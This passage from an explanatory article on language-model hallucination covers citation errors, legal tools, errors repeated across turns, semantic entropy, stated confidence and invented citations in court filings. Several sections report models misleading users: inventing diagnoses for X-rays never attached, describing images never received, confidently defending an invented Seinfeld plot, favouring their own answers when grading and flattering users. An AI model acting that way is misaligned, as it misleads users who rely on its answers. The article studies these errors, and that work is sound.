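| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Nearly all of GPT's improvement came from fewer bad references. With search, almost half of its claims still cited a real paper that did not support them.

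Fan and colleagues suggest that the cause is how often each kind of information appears online. A paper's title appears in many bibliographies, while the size of its third experiment may appear only in the full text. This fits the argument about singletons, and it explains why a model without search can produce a correct reference and then guess at the details. With search, the model may receive only the title and abstract if it cannot open the PDF.

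Claude's rate is lower partly because it cited encyclopedias far more often than GPT did, while GPT more often found research papers. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarize correctly, but a researcher who asked about a particular experiment may need the paper itself.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research software once advertised retrieval as a way to stop hallucination. In 2023, Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims in a preregistered study (they recorded their plan before collecting data). The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated less than GPT-4, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

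Those products and the models behind them are now old. The newer *HalluHard* took most of its legal questions from this study, but it tests general assistants instead of legal products. It also checks separate claims over three turns, so its rates of 33.0% and 35.6% with search do not show that general assistants are worse than the older legal tools.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did on these questions. Without search, its rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 35.6% with search at the default setting. Claude Opus 4.5 barely improved with more reasoning, going from 46.2% at the lowest setting to 44.8% at the highest, but the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. A longer answer with more citations gives a lawyer more to check and is not necessarily more reliable.

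In legal research, a search will usually find a well-known judgment, but the model still has to work out what the court decided, whether a later court overruled it and whether it applies in the user's jurisdiction.

### Errors carried into later turns

A chatbot usually receives the whole conversation again each time the user writes something. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the user's first two questions and $r_1$ is the model's first answer, the model draws its second answer from:

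$$p(r_2 \mid q_1, r_1, q_2)$$

The model's first answer becomes part of its input, just as the user's questions do. Suppose the model gave "chemist" a probability of 0.3 as Varnholt's profession and happened to sample that word. When the user then asks about her education, the model may assign a probability close to 1 to her being a chemist, although it has received no new information about her.

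Snowballing within one answer works the same way, but in a conversation the error can spread in two more ways. The user may believe the answer and ask which laboratory Varnholt worked in, and the question then looks like independent confirmation of the error. The model may also search for her laboratory, find a page about a different Varnholt and cite it.

In *HalluHard*, hallucination rates rose in later turns on the subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. This is direct evidence that models repeat their own errors, but because at least 80% of those references did not reappear, repetition can explain only some of the later errors. The follow-up questions may also have asked for finer details, which would make them harder even if the first answer had been right.

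Coding answers improved over the conversation. The first request was often broad, such as building a whole program, while later ones asked the model to fix a single function, which left less room for invention. The length of a conversation therefore matters less than whether the new question depends on an earlier claim that nobody has checked.

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answer from the input, unless the user pastes it back in as fact. "What was Ilse Varnholt's profession?" is a better check than "Was Ilse Varnholt a chemist?", which suggests an answer. The model may still make the same mistake, because a new conversation doesn't remove its original cause.

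### Files and images the model never received

If a user types "Summarize the attached report" and the upload fails, the model may receive only those four words. In its training text, a summary usually follows such a request, so a summary is a probable continuation. If the model also receives a file name such as "sales_report_Q3.pdf", it has enough detail to invent plausible figures.

This error should be easier to avoid than a wrong birthday, because the input shows that the file is missing. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which a researcher named Vohra analyzed nearly 11,700 answers from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions about chest X-rays, brain scans and pictures of skin conditions that were not attached. The models declined to give a diagnosis about 82% of the time. In the other 18%, or about 2,100 answers, they invented one.

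A high score on a test of image understanding does not establish that a model used the images. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, researchers at Stanford found that leading models given no images kept 70–80% of the scores they got with images on common benchmarks. The wording of a question and its answer options can reveal a lot about the answer. One model built by the researchers ranked first on a standard set of chest X-ray questions without access to any X-rays.

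Anthropic tests for this error, which it calls input hallucination, separately from false statements about the world, which it calls factual hallucinations. Testing for them separately is useful because more knowledge reduces factual hallucinations but cannot supply a document the user forgot to include. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model. One set of 500 prompts refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders, such as a gap where the user meant to paste a contract. The model scored better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

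A model may also receive only part of a file. In *Kimi K3 completely broken multimodal capabilities*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained that Kimi K3 described attached images from their file names and the conversation. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said that the software shrank each image, had a separate model describe it, and passed only the description to Kimi. The user disputed that Kimi received even the description. Either way, Kimi was answering questions about images it had never received, and its confident answers gave no sign of this. A quick way to check whether a model has a file is to ask for a detail that only the file contains, such as the last word on page 3.

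### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds nothing, the model may still guess. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested this with long documents and 204 questions about figures that the documents did not contain. The right response was to report that the figure was missing, so a model that always replied "not found" would score 100%. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 answered correctly 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, and that difference in method may account for some of its lead.

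Models seem more likely to guess about something obscure than about something that does not exist. When Fan and colleagues asked short questions about artworks and papers, models tended to abstain if the items were invented and guess if they were real but little-known, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The researchers suggest that an obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training data to make a question look answerable, but too few to answer it. This resembles the way familiar names suppressed Claude's default refusal. A model may therefore be most likely to guess about subjects that a search is least likely to find.

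A simple formula separates the errors that search can remove from those it leaves. Let $r$ be the chance that the search brings in the passage with the answer, and $m$ the chance that the model misreads that passage. If the passage is missing, the model answers anyway with probability $g$, and such an answer is wrong with probability $w$:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = r\,m + (1-r)\,g\,w$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $m$ at 5% and $w$ at 90%.

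| | $r$ | $g$ | Misread passages | Wrong guesses | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0% | 80% | 0% | 72% | 72% |
| Search | 90% | 80% | 4.5% | 7.2% | 11.7% |
| Better search | 97% | 80% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Same search, more abstention | 90% | 20% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 6.3% |

Search removes most of the errors in this example because most of them come from missing facts. It also corrects errors from outdated facts, as long as the current page ranks above the old ones. Once the model has search, teaching it to abstain helps slightly more than switching to a search engine that misses less than a third as many passages.

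Neither change reduces misreadings, so most of the remaining errors are misreadings, such as presenting a baptism as a birth or reading a contract term in its everyday sense. GPT-5.2's unsupported claims about research papers suggest that $m$ may be far higher than 5% in practice.

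## Which questions are risky and which warning signs work

A user can often tell that a question is risky before asking it. The risk is highest when few training documents contain the answer, when a more common answer fits most of the wording, or when the answer depends on something the prompt leaves out. These causes produce different errors, which need different checks. The last three rows of the table list safer kinds of question.

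| Kind of question | Cause | Likely error | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off date or detail, such as a minor composer's birthday | Few or no training documents contain it | A precise, plausible value that changes between attempts | Ask again in new conversations, then look for a primary source |
| An exact quotation or reference | The model must reproduce every word, name and number of something it may store poorly | A reworded quotation, an invented title, or a real paper that does not support the claim | Open the source and find the words or the result |
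| A rare case that resembles a famous one | The common pattern suppresses the unusual detail | The answer to the famous case | Ask about the unusual detail separately |
| A word with a local meaning | The usual meaning wins when the prompt lacks the definition | An answer that fits everyday usage and often stays the same | Paste in the source's own definition |
| A rule that differs by place or year | The prompt names no place or date, or the model lacks the local rule | Another country's rule, or last year's | Name the place and date, then read the official text |
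| A question with a false premise | In ordinary text, a reason usually follows the word "why", and training often rewards an answer over an objection | An explanation of something that never happened | Ask neutrally whether it happened |
| A summary of a qualified finding | Broad statements are more common, and raters may prefer them | A real result without its dose, comparison or patient group | Ask for those details by name and compare them with the original |
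| Safer: a famous fact that does not change | Thousands of documents state it | An occasional slip | Usually none |
| Safer: a detail in a short text that the user pastes in | The model can copy it | A misreading | Find the sentence in the text |
| Safer: work that a program can check, such as code with good tests | Running it exposes many errors | Code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere | Try unusual inputs |

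Users cannot count the training documents that contain an answer, but they can estimate the risk of error by asking how many people would have had a reason to write the answer down. Thousands have written that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*, while perhaps only a registrar recorded the birth of a minor composer. A question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to this risk, since a model that solves difficult mathematics may still invent the date of a village fair.

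Models can misstate one-off details that look well documented, such as economic growth in a particular quarter. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate and revise it later, so several figures circulate for the same quarter. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that models mix first estimates with later revisions, and mix figures from neighbouring periods. If an agency first reported growth of 2% and later revised it to 3%, a model might give 2.5%, a figure the agency never published. The models were precise on some recent statistics but did worse on older ones.

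References need to be checked outside the model, preferably against a library index. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented references, found that language models wrongly flagged real papers from 2024 and 2025 far more often than real papers from 2021 to 2023, and some models flagged nearly all recent papers. A model that has never encountered a new paper has little basis for telling it from an invented one.

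Questions about recently changed rules are risky even when the user names the place and year. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on medical, legal and policy, and software questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models made almost no errors on long-settled changes. On recent ones, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and a small Qwen model 61%, though the recent questions may also have been harder. Search results can add to the problem. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but adding one outdated document changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. A user who checks that a source exists should therefore also check its date.

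### Four questions before asking

"Who painted the *Mona Lisa*?" is a safe question because the answer appears in a great many documents, there is no similar painting to confuse with the *Mona Lisa*, and the answer doesn't depend on where or when the user asks.

The question "In which city did Ilse Varnholt die?" is about a one-off detail in an obscure person's life. An assistant may decline to answer, but it may name a city if the conversation has already treated her as a well-known composer. That answer is probably a guess, and the user would need to look for a death record or an obituary to check it.

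The third question comes from someone who has received a notice: "It arrived on Monday 1 June and we have ten Business Days to object, so when is the deadline?" By the usual meaning, the deadline is Monday 15 June. But if the contract defines a Business Day as any day except Sunday, Saturday 6 June counts and the deadline is Friday 12 June, so a user who relies on the usual meaning will miss it. The capital letters are a clue that the contract defines the term. Pasting in the definition should fix the answer, but asking the model to define "Business Day" probably won't.

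"How much can I pay into a tax-free savings account this year?" leaves out the country. The model may infer one from the language of the question, and its training text probably includes limits from many years. The answer may therefore be a real limit for another country or year, and finding the same figure in a search doesn't show that it applies to the user. The user should name the country and tax year, then read the tax authority's current page.

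A user can make all four predictions before seeing an answer. The usual warning signs appear only afterwards, and they would differ from one question to another.

### Semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question again is a good way to detect guesses. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) automated this test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used it to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that can change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. When they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

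The method takes ten answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second program judges. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

In the simplest version, $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If all ten have different meanings, $H$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The table shows the formula's results for invented answers to three of the questions above, first treating every wording as a separate answer and then grouping answers by meaning.

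| Question | Ten answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mona Lisa* | "Leonardo da Vinci" 5, "It was Leonardo" 3, "Leonardo painted it" 2 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Varnholt's place of death | Vienna 4, Graz 3, Linz 2, Salzburg 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Contract deadline | "15 June" 6, "Monday 15 June" 4 | 0.67 | 0 |

Without grouping, the correct answer about the *Mona Lisa* looks almost as doubtful as the guess about Varnholt. Grouping separates the two, but the wrong answer about the deadline gets the same perfect score as the correct answer about the painter.

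Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy without grouping scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a detector that reads activations scored 0.687. The method scored about the same on models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, but all the models tested, including Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old.

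The grouping can also raise false alarms. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The program counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Long answers have to be split into separate claims first, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other biography online. A program split the text into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. Entropy across these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

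### Asking again by hand

A user can do a rough version of this by turning the most important claim into a question and asking it in several new conversations. Two attempts are too few, because with the probabilities in the Varnholt row, two guesses would be the same city 30% of the time. Three would all match 10% of the time, and five about 1%.

Even then, agreement between answers is weaker evidence that a model is right than disagreement is that it's wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its answers vary on 18 of the 30 it gets wrong and on 7 of the 70 it gets right. The model is therefore wrong on 18 of the 25 questions where its answers vary (72%), but also on 12 of the 75 where they stay the same (16%).

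The share of errors that stay the same across repeated answers depends on the kind of question. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. Wu and Xiao found that when questions redefined words, disagreement among answers barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A model may also drop the same qualification every time, because the broad version of a finding is the more probable output. For the savings question, repeated answers might reveal the problem by naming different countries, or hide it by assuming the same country each time.

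Resampling therefore works better for the first row of the table of risky questions than for most other rows. It detects when a model has no fact to recall, but not when the model consistently recalls the wrong fact or applies the wrong meaning.

### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The number would be useful if it matched how often the model is right, or if it were at least higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time and those with 60% are right 40% of the time, both numbers are too high, but the user still knows to check the 60% answers first.

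Findings differ on whether a model's stated confidence is more reliable than the probabilities inside the network. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated in chat models. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues that found it less accurate. Most chat windows hide the probabilities, so users can usually see only the stated confidence.

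Stated confidence is most useful when something in the question looks unfamiliar. In Wu and Xiao's tests, it separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well for invented words, but slightly worse than chance for familiar words with a new meaning. It should be more informative about Varnholt's place of death than about the contract deadline, because the phrase "ten Business Days" looks familiar.

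### Asking for an answer only if the model is sure

"Answer only if you are sure" is a scoring rule in everyday words, and Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated penalties shows roughly how far such a rule can be trusted. If $a$ is the share of a model's attempted answers that were right, its average score per attempt with a penalty of three points was:

$$a - 3(1-a) = 4a - 3$$

This is negative only when $a$ is below 75%, the threshold that the penalty sets for answering. All four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right. By the same reasoning, fewer than 90% were right when the penalty was nine points.

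The request still helps somewhat, because the models generally abstained more as the penalty rose. It prevents some guesses about obscure facts, but it also leads a cautious model to withhold some right answers. It doesn't prevent errors that occur without an internal sign of doubt. An exact threshold, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure", is more informative than the word "sure", but users should expect accuracy below the threshold.

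Challenging an answer is less informative. Early chatbots often gave up correct answers when a user objected, so a retreat did not show that the first answer was wrong. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that this habit has largely disappeared from newer models. But a model can also defend a wrong answer. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg describes how Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted a user who correctly remembered an episode of *Seinfeld*. Even at its maximum thinking setting, the model replaced the episode's main character with one who seemed to fit the story better and invented a girlfriend named Gwen. This is one blogger's test, and shubhamg reports that the grading software also produced false results about ten times. Still, the example fits the row on rare cases that resemble famous ones, and it suggests that a firm reply is no more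 reliable a sign than a retreat.

### How people judge answers

Most users judge an answer by how it reads. To test how well this works, Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The multiple-choice questions used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, and the trivia questions used a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, but did not show it to participants.

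People overestimated how often the models were right. The difference between people's confidence and the model's own is called the calibration gap. The models' probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some opened with words that expressed low confidence, others medium or high. When the wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers could use this result more easily than users can, because the method needs the model's probability, which is hidden from users.

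Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right, so someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the same questions came with both longer and shorter explanations. A long answer to the question about Varnholt's death, with a street address and a cause, deserves no more trust than one that only names a city.

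People also judge a model by its other answers. Someone who can explain quantum mechanics can nearly always add two numbers, so people may assume the same of a chatbot. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) collected data on how people generalise from one answer to another, found the pattern predictable, and linked it to the tasks people choose to give a model. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on those tasks than a less capable one.

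An invented example with 100 possible tasks shows how this can happen. People give the weaker model only tasks it can do. They see the stronger model succeed at difficult tasks, so they trust it with nearly everything, including ten tasks that look easy but that it gets wrong.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do | 60 | 90 |
| Tasks people give it | 50 | 95 |
| Right | 50 | 85 |
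| Wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Net value if an error costs ten times what a success is worth | 50 | −15 |

The mechanisms suggest that it is better to generalise between subjects that are about equally well known. If a model gives the right year for the first performance of *The Magic Flute*, that is some evidence that it will be right about other famous operas, but very little about Varnholt's. An error about one minor composer is a reason to doubt what the model says about others.

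Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations, and Vafa and colleagues measured the expectations people already had. Neither group taught participants why models make errors, so their studies don't show whether learning this would help people judge better. Vafa and colleagues suggest testing interfaces that help people understand where a model performs well, and they expect people's generalisations to change with experience.

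### How quickly advice goes out of date

Warnings about particular errors can become outdated. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation.

This was one of 50 widely cited findings that the two Stanford researchers retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results and compared the trend's level in September 2026 with the original effect. A score of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They call a finding expired if it scores 0.2 or below.

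| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, invented names of software packages, hallucinations in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own answers when grading, praising what the user already likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

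An error can still happen after the finding about it has "expired". If the score for citations is the new share of fakes divided by the old one, the finding expires when the trend falls to 11%, or about one fake citation in nine. Some models can be worse than the trend. The leading models do far better than that threshold, and the case study in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) puts them at or near zero.

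The findings went out of date at very different speeds. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports that those that no longer hold lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple sums within about six weeks, while one racial stereotype lasted more than three years. The average covers only findings that went out of date, and about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication.

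Widely cited faults may also fade faster than others. Developers read the papers that report them and can train against them, and some of the published test questions may have entered later training data. A company has more reason to fix a famous error, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", than a wrong reading of one firm's contract.

The causes in the table of risky questions suggest which warnings will last. When a model makes an error because it lacks a fact, training on more documents or remembering them better can fix it. This helps with references to well-known papers and, more slowly, with niche subjects, where Queen and Zou found that hallucinations had weakened but not disappeared. Warnings should last longer for questions that depend on which country a user lives in or how an unseen contract defines a word, because more knowledge can't supply those details.

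Published tests often cover models that are already old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the models had been out for a median of 474 days at publication. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. More than two thirds of the 2026 publications tested models at least a year old. Turner gives the example of a *PLOS One* paper from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Answer keys can also go out of date. Hu and colleagues point out that this can happen to their own test, since a scientist may later win the prize a question depends on.

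A user reading such a warning should check the model's name and release date before looking at the percentage. A small test of the current model on the user's own kind of question may be more useful than a large study of an old model.

### Why courts still find invented citations

Court records seem to contradict the finding that invented citations have become less common. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI, usually fake citations. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

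A running total can only go up, so the number of new cases each quarter is more informative. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth quarter, he had counted 117, which would come to about 200 for the full quarter at the same pace. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

The decline is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026. Yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have added many of them afterward. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way. Lawyers may also have started to check citations more carefully after reading about colleagues' fines, and the counts don't show how much of the decline is due to this rather than to better models.

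Cases can keep arriving for some time after models improve, because a court rules weeks or months after someone files a document, and the writer may have used an older or cheaper model. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and self-represented litigants responsible had most often used chatbots. Judges and opposing lawyers also know what to look for now, so a larger share of fakes reaches the database.

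If use grows fast enough, the number of fake citations can rise while the error rate falls. If people request a million citations and 20% are fake, they receive 200,000 fakes. If they later request 100 million and 0.3% are fake, they receive 300,000. Courts and libraries then have more fakes to deal with, although the model is far more reliable for each user.

The database measures neither quantity directly. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed and mere allegations, though it includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That is fair for the cases courts have found, but the number they missed is unknown.

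Invented references can be counted more widely in scientific papers, because a program can look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. The number of references that matched no real work rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and a conservative estimate is that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. Invented references were most common in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams of researchers early in their careers. They disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, as one would expect if a model is most likely to follow a topic with a familiar name.

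Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of these references, and the rest remain in the literature. A model with web search can find one in a published bibliography and repeat it, citing a real page as the source. A reader therefore has to find the work itself to confirm that it exists, because a listing in another work's bibliography is not enough.
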